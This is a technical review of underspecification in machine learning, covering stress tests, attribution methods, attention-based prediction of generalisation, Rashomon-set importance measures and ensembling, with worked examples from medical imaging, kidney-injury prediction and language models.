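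Letting users choose the model they find clearest does not solve the problem either. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) used 92 configurations of a model that predicts demand for rental bikes, all with comparable accuracy. The software adapted the choice of model to each user's responses, and different users ended up with different models. These differences may be harmless when the aim is readability, but a readable model can still rely on the wrong evidence.

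None of these studies gave people two equally accurate models from the same pipeline. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a simulated reader, in a setup that almost exactly matches D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification. They added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests until the two had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

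The simulated reader looked at explanations of a few reviews, distrusted every artificial feature in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. It picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the other explanation methods. It did better still when software selected reviews that covered many different features, especially when it could see only a few reviews. So the explanations contained information about the difference between the two forests that validation accuracy did not reveal.

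But the simulated reader always recognised an artificial feature and acted on it, so the experiment tested only whether the explanations showed the cue. Giving the same pairs of forests to people, without telling them which features were artificial, would also test whether they recognise the cue and act on it.

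## Behavioural tests and analysis of model internals

Attributions give indirect evidence of how a model will behave on a new kind of input. Developers can also test the model on such inputs or examine its internal computation. Either approach can reveal differences between retrained models that attributions miss. But testing requires inputs that expose these differences, and examining the computation requires someone to interpret it.

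### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests to check what they call a contract, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave. Their tests are stratified, shifted or contrastive.

A stratified test compares accuracy across groups within the ordinary test set, because an average can hide a large difference. Suppose a tenth of patients have dark skin, and two classifiers each diagnose 90% of all patients correctly. One could be right for 90% of both groups, and the other for 80% of patients with dark skin and 91% of the rest. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a classifier of skin conditions ten times, with different random weights in the final stage of training, and compared the copies' accuracy across skin types. Accuracy varies more by chance in small groups, so they also shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce.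 For one medium-brown skin type (798 images), accuracy varied more between copies than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). Because they tested four skin types, one such result is only weak evidence that the copies differ.

A shifted test measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier, all starting from the same pre-trained network. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary test photographs, on heavily corrupted copies of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The standard deviation across versions is in brackets.

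| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The sign of underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50, which is more than 20 times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. The drop in average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% is not itself a sign, because all the copies do badly on pixelated images. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict which copies would do well on the corrupted ones. The spread is much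 smaller for brightness and ObjectNet, so a pipeline can nearly determine one kind of behaviour while leaving another undetermined.

A contrastive test changes one thing in an input that should make no difference to the output, so it can be used without knowing the correct output. D'Amour and colleagues used such a test on BERT, a language model. They trained it from five seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five resulting models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They had the fine-tuned models rate "a doctor is walking" against "a woman is walking" and against "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. A model that doesn't associate an occupation with either sex should give both pairs the same rating.

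All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But when the researchers compared each model's preference for "woman" over "man" with the share of women in each occupation, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, with little effect on their test results.

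### Kidney-injury models that react to the time of day

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among hospital patients. Early treatment can improve outcomes. Tomašev and colleagues designed the model, which reads a patient's electronic record in six-hour steps and estimates the risk of injury within the next 48 hours. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2015.

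These records describe both the patient and the way the hospital works. Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, is a direct sign of kidney function. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad routine panel. Patients who need closer monitoring often have extra samples taken at other times for a shorter panel. So a short panel at an unusual hour suggests that a doctor is already worried. A model can use this clue successfully until it is used at a hospital with different routines.

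The researchers trained 15 recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward in a memory, using five seeds for each of three memory cell designs. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (PRAUC), which is high when a model catches most injuries without raising many false alarms. After adjustment for how common injuries were, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61, so ordinary testing gave little reason to prefer one over another.

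The researchers then altered the test records in two ways. In the first version, they shifted each patient's whole history by a fixed number of hours, so that a morning blood test might appear to come from the evening. In the second, they made the same shift and also removed all blood tests except a basic panel of seven, which includes creatinine. A model that used only the patient's physiology should have made nearly the same predictions. Instead, performance fell and the scores of the 15 models spread further apart, especially in the second version.

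Part of that spread could come from the three cell designs, but D'Amour and colleagues also compared two networks that differed only in their seed. They looked at blood tests taken between midnight and 6 a.m. Altering the records substantially changed both networks' risk estimates, but one network was far more sensitive than the other. Many estimates crossed the alarm threshold, and most of the resulting changes in decisions involved different patients or times in the two networks. If a hospital changed its rounds, the seed would therefore partly determine which patients the model missed.

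Some reaction to these changes may be reasonable, because kidney function varies over the day and the other blood tests contain information about the patient. But this doesn't explain why two networks with the same design and training data react so differently. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also trained a model without the time of day, and it did just as well on the ordinary test. So the training data did not force the models to use the time, whereas in a structural failure they would have.

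An attribution might have given the time of day a higher score in one network than in the other, but it would not have shown how many alarms would change, or for whom. A stress test measures this directly, and a hospital can judge whether the number of changed alarms is acceptable without deciding which attribution baseline is best.

### Someone has to choose what to test

The kidney researchers knew what to alter because other scientists had already questioned whether the model's associations made physiological sense. Nobody thought to test the effect of the copyright tag on the horse photographs or the blue bands around the aeroplanes until they saw heat maps, although either test would have been easy to run.

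Running a standard set of tests doesn't solve this problem, because a model's score on one test may not predict its score on another. D'Amour and colleagues found that the image classifiers' accuracies on different kinds of corruption were only weakly correlated. They also tested 100 copies of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. These copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on tests that added spelling mistakes, extra negations or misleading overlaps in wording. Doing well on one of these tests was usually a poor guide to doing well on another. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend designing tests for each application with people who know the field, instead of relying on fixed benchmarks.

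Researchers can also run several copies of a model on unlabelled data from the place where it will be used and count how often they disagree, without having to guess the cue in advance. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs. But the copies were also much less accurate on ObjectNet, which gave them more chances to make different mistakes. A high rate of disagreement is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't identify the evidence behind it. A low rate doesn't rule out a bad cue, because the copies may all rely on the same one.

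### Querying a model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing an already chosen feature by changing it many times and recording the model's output. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this approach, because the approach measures the model's outputs near the input directly instead of inferring them from an attribution.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a feature can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature varies over a range of width $\delta$. The analyst tries $n$ random values in that range and concludes that the model relies on the feature if the output changes. If the model ignores the feature, the output never changes, so there are no false alarms. The probability of detecting a reliance that does exist is

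$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. The limit on slope matters because a steep enough function could hide a large change between any two values the analyst tries. With the limit, a change of size $\varepsilon$ needs a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ to build up and the same distance to disappear. Except at the edge of the range, it therefore affects a stretch at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, and a random value lands there with probability at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$.

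For a slope limit of 1, an output change of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, that probability is 0.4. Five queries would detect the reliance 92% of the time. Checking ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90%, because the model may respond only to an unusual combination of values. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and at that rate 20 features would take about 200 million. Real networks may also have much steeper slopes, and analysts usually don't know the slope limit.

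Finding any change that could matter takes that much computation. Someone who already suspects a particular watermark can remove it from a few hundred images and run one extra query per image. Attributions don't necessarily take less computation. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP from 500 feature subsets and 100 background samples, which takes about 50,000 model evaluations for each explained example. They needed only 20 altered copies of the example to find out how the output actually responded to a feature, or 200 queries for ten features.

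Looking at each output separately also preserves information that SHAP averages away. A single query about a patient with the lung shadow but no scanner mark would distinguish the model that needs both features from the one that needs only one of them, even though their SHAP scores are identical. The analyst would still have to decide whether such a patient could come to the hospital, since a direct query can also use an unrealistic input.

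### Comparing models through their training examples

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) looks for differences between models by comparing which training examples each one depends on, so nobody has to name a feature first. If a model recognises spiders by their webs, removing training pictures of webs should change its predictions for other spiders on webs. The change should be smaller for a model that recognises spiders by their bodies.

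To measure this, the researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data. For each test image, they fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts a model's output from the list of training images that model saw. The formula's weights estimate how much each training image affects the prediction. Because every model learns from the same pool of images, the weights are directly comparable, even between a neural network and a decision tree.

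ModelDiff compares two learning algorithms, meaning two complete ways of turning data into a model. For each test image, it scales the two datamodels $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ to length 1 and removes from one the part that points in the same direction as the other:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}.$$

Suppose there are only two training pictures of spiders, the first without a web and the second with one. If the datamodels are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1, 0)$, the remainder is $(0, 0.6)$, so the picture with the web distinguishes the first algorithm from the second. With thousands of pictures, the software finds directions that recur in these remainders and collects the test images that fit each direction best. A person then looks for a feature those images share, adds it to other images, and measures how the models' confidence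 changes.

| Algorithms compared | Average test accuracy | Feature added | Change in average confidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without data augmentation | 89% and 81% | Spider web | "Spider": +11 and +1 |
| With and without data augmentation | 89% and 81% | Yellow polka dots | "Salamander": +14 and +2 |
| With and without pre-training | 89% and 64% | Yellow patch | "Landbird": −4 and +12 |
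| Small and large training steps | 89% and 93% | Two bright rectangles | "Truck": +7 and +2 |

(Data augmentation adds cropped and mirrored copies of the training images. In the last comparison, the algorithms also differed in how many images they processed at each step.)

The method found differences that nobody had specified in advance, and each passed a contrastive test. However, some effects are small, and a 7-point rise in confidence may not change many labels. The algorithms also differed in accuracy by 4 to 25 points, so these comparisons are not examples of underspecification. More encouragingly, Shah and colleagues found similar directions when they used only test images on which the two algorithms made the same predictions, so comparing those predictions would have shown no difference.

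Shah and colleagues designed ModelDiff to ignore differences caused by the random seed, because they wanted to study design choices. Its datamodels describe how an algorithm behaves on average over many training runs. If one seed in ten produces a scanner model, the average would mostly describe the lung models. An analyst could treat each seed as a separate algorithm, but a seed that produces a scanner model when all the data is used for training may not do so with a random subset.

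Training so many models also takes a lot of compute. Shah and colleagues recovered similar datamodels with a tenth as many models, but a developer with enough compute to train even that many could instead run stress tests on a large number of retrained copies. The choice depends on whether the developer needs more models to test or more ideas about what to test for.

### Predicting new behaviour from attention patterns

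Examining the internals of two models might reveal a difference even when they agree on every familiar input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer contains many attention heads. At each position in a text, a head distributes weight across the positions it can read, which determines how much information it takes from each.

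Their main task was to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Both accept `(())` and reject `(()(`. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as `())(`, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

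Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 15 combinations of seeds. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, many followed the counting rule, others mostly followed the nesting rule, and some fell in between. A further 18 models accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong, so ordinary testing gave no sign of it. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from an early stage of training, before the models had learned anything better.

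The researchers then looked for a pattern in how the heads handled familiar strings. Read from left to right, a string breaks the nesting rule wherever the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, this first happens at the third symbol. Some heads consistently gave different weight to positions where the rule was broken than to the others. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

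Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head. So a hierarchical head is good evidence that a model will follow the nesting rule, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it won't.

For a stricter test, the researchers measured how well different kinds of information identified the nesting models among models held back from the analysis. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

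| Information used | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's training settings were more useful than its attention patterns when the data used to fit the predictors included their combination. The attention patterns became more useful when the researchers tested a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from that data. Copies of a model that differ only in their seed have identical settings, so the settings can't distinguish them.

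### Why a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads caused models to follow the nesting rule by making every head spread its attention evenly, which erased the pattern. They distinguished two types of head. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to positions that broke the rule. Sign-matching heads did so only if the string also ended with too many closing parentheses, and otherwise favoured the remaining positions.

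Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads were both more common in models that followed the nesting rule. When the researchers erased the heads' patterns, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less often, as expected if those heads helped to apply it. But models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The sign-matching pattern was therefore evidence that a model followed the nesting rule, even though it interfered with applying the rule.

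This is possible because an indicator and what it predicts can have a common cause. Studies have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers, but dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change their response. Similarly, training that leads a model to the nesting rule may also tend to produce sign-matching heads as a by-product. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation and an alternative, that the heads help on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

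The reversal appeared only when the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified them using only familiar strings, removing either type tended to make models follow the nesting rule less often. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. So an analyst who has seen only familiar data may not know what a head will do on new data, let alone whether it will help.

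Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on the new ones. Testing the heads only on held-out data would have suggested that they hardly mattered. Like held-out accuracy, interventions inside a model can therefore fail to show what matters on new inputs, because other parts of the network may compensate only on familiar ones.

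### Whether equally accurate language models share mechanisms

Li and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a real underspecified pipeline. It used 79 small language models that differed essentially only in their random seed. The models turned statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. They could learn to move either the first such verb in the sentence or the one in the main clause. Both rules give the same question for "The girl does know the boys who do sing", but they differ on "The girl who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first verb gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the girl who sing does dance?"

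All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences but differed on sentences of the second kind. In 59 of them, at least one attention head in the first three layers put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's verb in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Most of the models therefore shared an internal feature that a person can recognise.

Models that shared this feature did not always behave alike. Based on Li and colleagues' published error rates, about 45 of the 59 models with such a head mostly preferred the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without one. The head is thus useful evidence about a model, with an AUC of 0.76, but about 14 models had it and still mostly moved the wrong verb. Erasing the heads' attention patterns barely changed the models' behaviour on either familiar or new sentences.

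The differences between copies of BERT also suggest that language models with similar scores don't all work the same way. If two copies respond differently to gender stereotypes, their computations must differ. But networks with different internals can compute the same function, so only a difference in outputs shows that two models compute different functions.

It's hard to say how far these results extend to large language models. The question-forming models had about 19 million parameters and a vocabulary of 71 words. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, and random variation to have a smaller effect without disappearing. They also already knew both candidate rules, which made it much easier to recognise a relevant pattern. In an ordinary language model, an analyst would have to discover the candidate rules as well.

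### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that studying a model's internals could become part of evaluating it. They argue that an interpretation can distinguish a sound method from a brittle shortcut where a benchmark score can't, provided it meets three standards. It must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show it to be wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning analysts find the same mechanism again under slightly different conditions. It must also be predictive, meaning analysts can use it to predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

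They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from a model's internal activity, as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts chosen by experts, are falsifiable but not predictive. Attention fails every standard. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into many separate concepts, fail the reproducibility standard.

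Lee and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder, trained on chat conversations, that found a feature that made a model refuse harmful requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also cite Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two analyses of one network can produce different lists of concepts, different lists from two networks may not mean that the networks differ. As with saliency maps, the analyst needs to know how much the results vary for a single model before comparing models.

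The verdict on attention is too harsh as a general rule, because Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict behaviour on new inputs in two different tasks. Their results also show that attention heads can be predictive even when the obvious causal explanation of them is wrong, as it was for the sign-matching heads. Prediction may be enough for choosing between retrained copies, but an analyst who wants to repair a copy needs to know the cause, because removing the wrong part could make the model worse.

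The reproducibility standard also needs care in an underspecified pipeline. Lee and colleagues want methods to find the same mechanism across runs, which is reasonable if the runs are repeated analyses of one model. If the runs are retrained copies, a good method should sometimes find different mechanisms, since the copies may work differently.

Analysts who look inside a model may still need to test it on new inputs, as an example from Lee and colleagues shows. They describe a hypothetical translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and every training sentence fits both readings. To decide between them, an analyst has to run the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job. Similarly, if an internal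 unit is active whenever the lung shadow and the scanner mark are both present and silent whenever both are absent, its activity on the hospital's own patients won't show which of the two it responds to.

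## Using explanations across many models to judge reliability

Suppose a developer has established, through an attribution or otherwise, that a model uses the lung shadow and ignores the scanner mark. To conclude that the model will work at another hospital, the developer also needs to know two things that an attribution doesn't show: that the shadow means the same thing there, and that the model draws the right conclusion from it.

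The attribution may also be wrong about the model. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that either group could help predict the label. Their network's accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test data, so the network was relying on them. But LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data.

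An attribution can correctly identify a cue that does no harm. As D'Amour and colleagues point out, whether the kidney-injury models' reliance on hospital routines causes problems depends on how stable those routines are where the models are used.

A model can also use a relevant feature wrongly. Ross and colleagues describe a model meant to decide which pneumonia patients most needed care. It learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, because patients with asthma had received better care and so had done better. A doctor who saw only that asthma was important to the model would probably approve, since asthma does matter in pneumonia. A signed attribution would show the mistake, but a heat map, which shows only location, might not.

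### Reporting a range instead of one explanation

Even a sound explanation of one model leaves open what the next training run will rely on. One response is to report how much any good model might rely on a feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* first defines the reliance of a single model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{e_{\mathrm{switch}}(f)}{e_{\mathrm{orig}}(f)},$$

where $e_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary expected loss and $e_{\mathrm{switch}}$ is its loss when every patient gets the feature value of another patient chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this number over the Rashomon set:

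$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f)\Big].$$

The ratio is undefined for a model that makes no errors, so the X-ray case needs a small change. Suppose the shadow and the mark still always occur together, but match the diagnosis for only 90% of patients, sick and healthy alike. Four simple rules then do equally well:

| Rule for calling a patient sick | Error | Reliance on the shadow | Reliance on the mark |
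|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow present | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| Mark present | 10% | 1 | 5 |
| Both present | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Either present | 10% | 3 | 3 |

Scrambling the mark makes the second rule's predictions random, so its error rises from 10% to 50%. The rule that needs both features is still wrong for 10% of the half of patients who have no shadow. Its error among patients with a shadow rises to 50% because half of them now lack the mark. Its overall error is therefore 30%, three times the original. If the class contains only these four rules, the model class reliance for the mark ranges from 1 to 5.

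If the lower end of the range is 1, some good model ignores the mark, and a better training procedure could in principle produce that model. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the mark, as one would expect from a structural failure. A high upper end is only a warning, because the Rashomon set may include models that the pipeline never produces.

The paper also defines a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among patients who match on all the others. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but in the example, patients who match on the shadow also match on the mark. Scrambling therefore changes nothing, so all four rules have a reliance of 1. Conditional SHAP failed on the original X-ray case for the same reason.

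Separate ranges also hide trade-offs between features. Both features in the table have a range of 1 to 5, which seems to allow a good model that relies on neither. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) preserves these trade-offs by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together. Using this approach, Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin found that models of reoffending that relied more on race relied less on criminal history.

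Ranges can help assess a model that outsiders can't inspect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* fitted flexible models to the scores that COMPAS, a proprietary tool for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, gave defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among models that predicted the scores nearly as well as a reference model, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. If at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, scrambling those two variables could raise the error of COMPAS by at most 56% (or 73%, allowing for sampling error), but nobody can check that assumption without access to COMPAS.

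Computing the range for neural networks was still an open problem when that paper appeared. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) lists the model classes whose Rashomon sets researchers can now compute or approximate. They include decision trees, risk scores, additive models and one family of neural networks that classify by comparing parts of an input with learned examples. For most networks, developers still have to sample the set by retraining.

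### When the range itself is unstable

The range of reliance on a feature across good models can depend heavily on which examples are in the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 random resamples from an artificial dataset of 124 examples and found all the good decision trees for each. The number of good trees per resample varied from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured reliance by subtraction, so 0 means no reliance. For one feature, reliance ranged from $-0.1$ to 0.33 across the good trees for one resample, and from 0.33 to 0.36 across those for another. An analyst would conclude from the first resample that a good model can ignore the feature, but from the second that every good model relies on it.

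Their remedy is to average over resamples and report a whole distribution. If $\mathcal{R}_b$ is the Rashomon set for resample $b$ and $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ to model $f$, the Rashomon importance distribution is

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}\right],$$

the average share of good models for which the feature's importance is at most $k$. Suppose 8 of 10 good trees rely on a feature in one resample, and 300 of 1,000 do in another. The average share is 55%, because each resample counts equally, however many trees it has. In simulations with known answers, intervals from this method contained the true importance about 95% of the time.

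Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells to find genes that predict how active the virus is. The gene LINC00486 ranked highest, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of good trees on average. Ordinary model class reliance would have missed it, because the range it gave for the gene included zero in 96.2% of resamples. Donnelly and colleagues call the LINC00486 result strong evidence that good models need the gene, but this overstates it, because about a fifth of the good trees did not rely on the gene.

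The distribution also gives every tree in a resample the same weight, while a training algorithm may be much more likely to produce some trees than others. The 78.4% is therefore not the probability that the next trained model will rely on the gene. A developer could estimate that probability by applying the same calculation to retrained copies of the model.

*But Are You Sure?* constructs sets of explanations that, with high probability, contain the explanation of the best possible model. This suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but a developer usually has to judge one particular model, which may not be the best one and whose explanation can lie outside the set.

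### Keeping only what every good model agrees on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, report only the statements about features on which all good models agree. For one prediction, they first drop any feature that raises the output in some good models and lowers it in others. They then rank feature $j$ above feature $i$ only if

$$|\phi_i(h,x)| \le |\phi_j(h,x)| \quad\text{for every good model } h.$$

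If two good models disagree on the order of two features, that pair stays unranked. The result is a partial order, which avoids the conflict that Caraker and colleagues proved because it doesn't have to order every pair.

In a toy example, Laberge and colleagues trained five networks on data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play symmetrical roles. At a symmetrical input, four of the networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ and one ranked them the other way. Averaging the scores also puts $x_2$ ahead, at 4.65 to 3.90, even though the two features are equally important there. The network with the opposite ranking had the second-lowest test error of the five, so there was no good reason to discount it. The partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other but puts both above a third feature, as all five networks did.

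For some classes of model, the method can cover the whole Rashomon set without sampling. Laberge and colleagues predicted house prices with additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. The houses were worth roughly $50,000 to $500,000, and a model counted as good if its error was no more than about $200 above the best model's. Still, the good models' predictions for the cheapest house ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. Lacking a garage lowered that house's predicted price in the best-fitting model but raised it in some other good models, so the explanation left that feature out.

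The pairs that remain unranked are the most useful for finding underspecification. In the X-ray case, the shadow and the mark would be such a pair, so the developer would know what to test next. Agreement is less informative about reliability, because every good model may rank the scanner mark first if it is the better predictor in the training data. The partial order will then rank it first too.

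### What averaging does to underspecification

Developers can also average the models themselves and explain the result. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Dan Ley and colleagues tested this on five financial datasets. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights and combined some of them into ensembles. The most important features were more similar between two ensembles than between two single networks, and ensembling did not reduce test accuracy.

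Plain averaging needed many networks, so the researchers tried two shortcuts. One adds random noise to a trained network's weights and averages over the resulting variants. The other finds a path of weights between two trained networks along which the loss barely changes, and takes more networks from that path. Combining the shortcuts improved results up to fivefold over plain averaging with the same number of trained networks.

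More consistent explanations don't necessarily come from a more reliable model. In the original X-ray case, suppose a share $p$ of training runs produces the scanner model and the rest produce the lung model. The average of many runs has weights close to $(1-p, p)$. Any two large ensembles are then nearly the same function, so averaging really has removed the underspecification. At a hospital where every image carries the mark, the ensemble gives a healthy patient the score

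$$-(1-p) + p = 2p - 1.$$

If one run in ten produces a scanner model, the score is $-0.8$ and the diagnosis is correct, so averaging has protected the hospital from an unlucky seed. If six runs in ten do, the score is 0.2, and every ensemble calls every healthy patient sick. The ensembles' explanations would agree almost perfectly, and the developer would have discarded the 40% of models that worked.

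D'Amour and colleagues warn more generally that averaging all near-optimal models may do worse on stress tests than carefully choosing one, since some of these models are known to do badly in new settings. As a compromise, they suggest averaging only models that already meet the application's requirements. In the example, that means testing each model with the mark altered before averaging.

Averaging is more misleading if a hospital uses one network but shows doctors the ensemble's explanation. The explanation would then stay stable across retrainings even if the network had switched from using lung features to using scanner features. Selective ensembles, which Emily Black and colleagues proposed, keep the disagreement visible by making no prediction when the models disagree too much. In the X-ray case, a selective ensemble would work normally at the first hospital but stop giving diagnoses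 for healthy patients at the second.

### Explanations as extra requirements

If a pipeline is underspecified because held-out accuracy doesn't determine which model it returns, the developer can add requirements until it does. Ross and colleagues add a requirement about the explanation. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

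$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The first term rewards right answers. The middle term penalises the model when a small change to a marked input would change its predicted probabilities. The last term discourages large weights.

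The linear X-ray model shows why this can work. Penalising its slope on the scanner mark changes the objective to

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \lambda w_2^2.$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the only optimal weights are $(1, 0)$, so every seed produces the lung model, which still makes no errors. In the structural version, where a tenth of sick patients have no shadow, ignoring the mark raises the lowest possible squared error from 0 to 0.19. These results fit D'Amour and colleagues' conjecture that added constraints need not reduce held-out accuracy when the main problem is underspecification.

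Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the colours of the corners and the other on three pixels in the top row. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it. When they penalised it for using the corners, it learned the top-row rule. Retraining with new seeds would therefore have missed the top-row rule, even though it also worked.

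They also used this to search for alternatives without an expert. The software trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another model with a penalty on those inputs, and repeats until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then inspect the models and choose one. On the coloured images, the search found both rules, and after that it produced no more accurate models. For a developer who doesn't know which cue to worry about, this is probably a better use of computing time than training with many more random seeds, because each new model has to rely on different evidence.

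A low penalty doesn't prove that a model ignores the marked input. The scanner mark takes only the values $-1$ and 1. A network that computes $\sin(\pi x_2/2)$ outputs $-1$ and 1 at those two values, so it relies on the mark completely, yet its slope is zero at both. Training may not often find such functions, but the penalty doesn't rule them out. In Viviano and colleagues' test on chest X-rays, networks trained with a gradient penalty still did no better than guessing on the pneumonia task. Once a developer has trained a model to produce a good explanation, that explanation is no longer independent evidence that the model is sound, so the developer needs a separate stress test.

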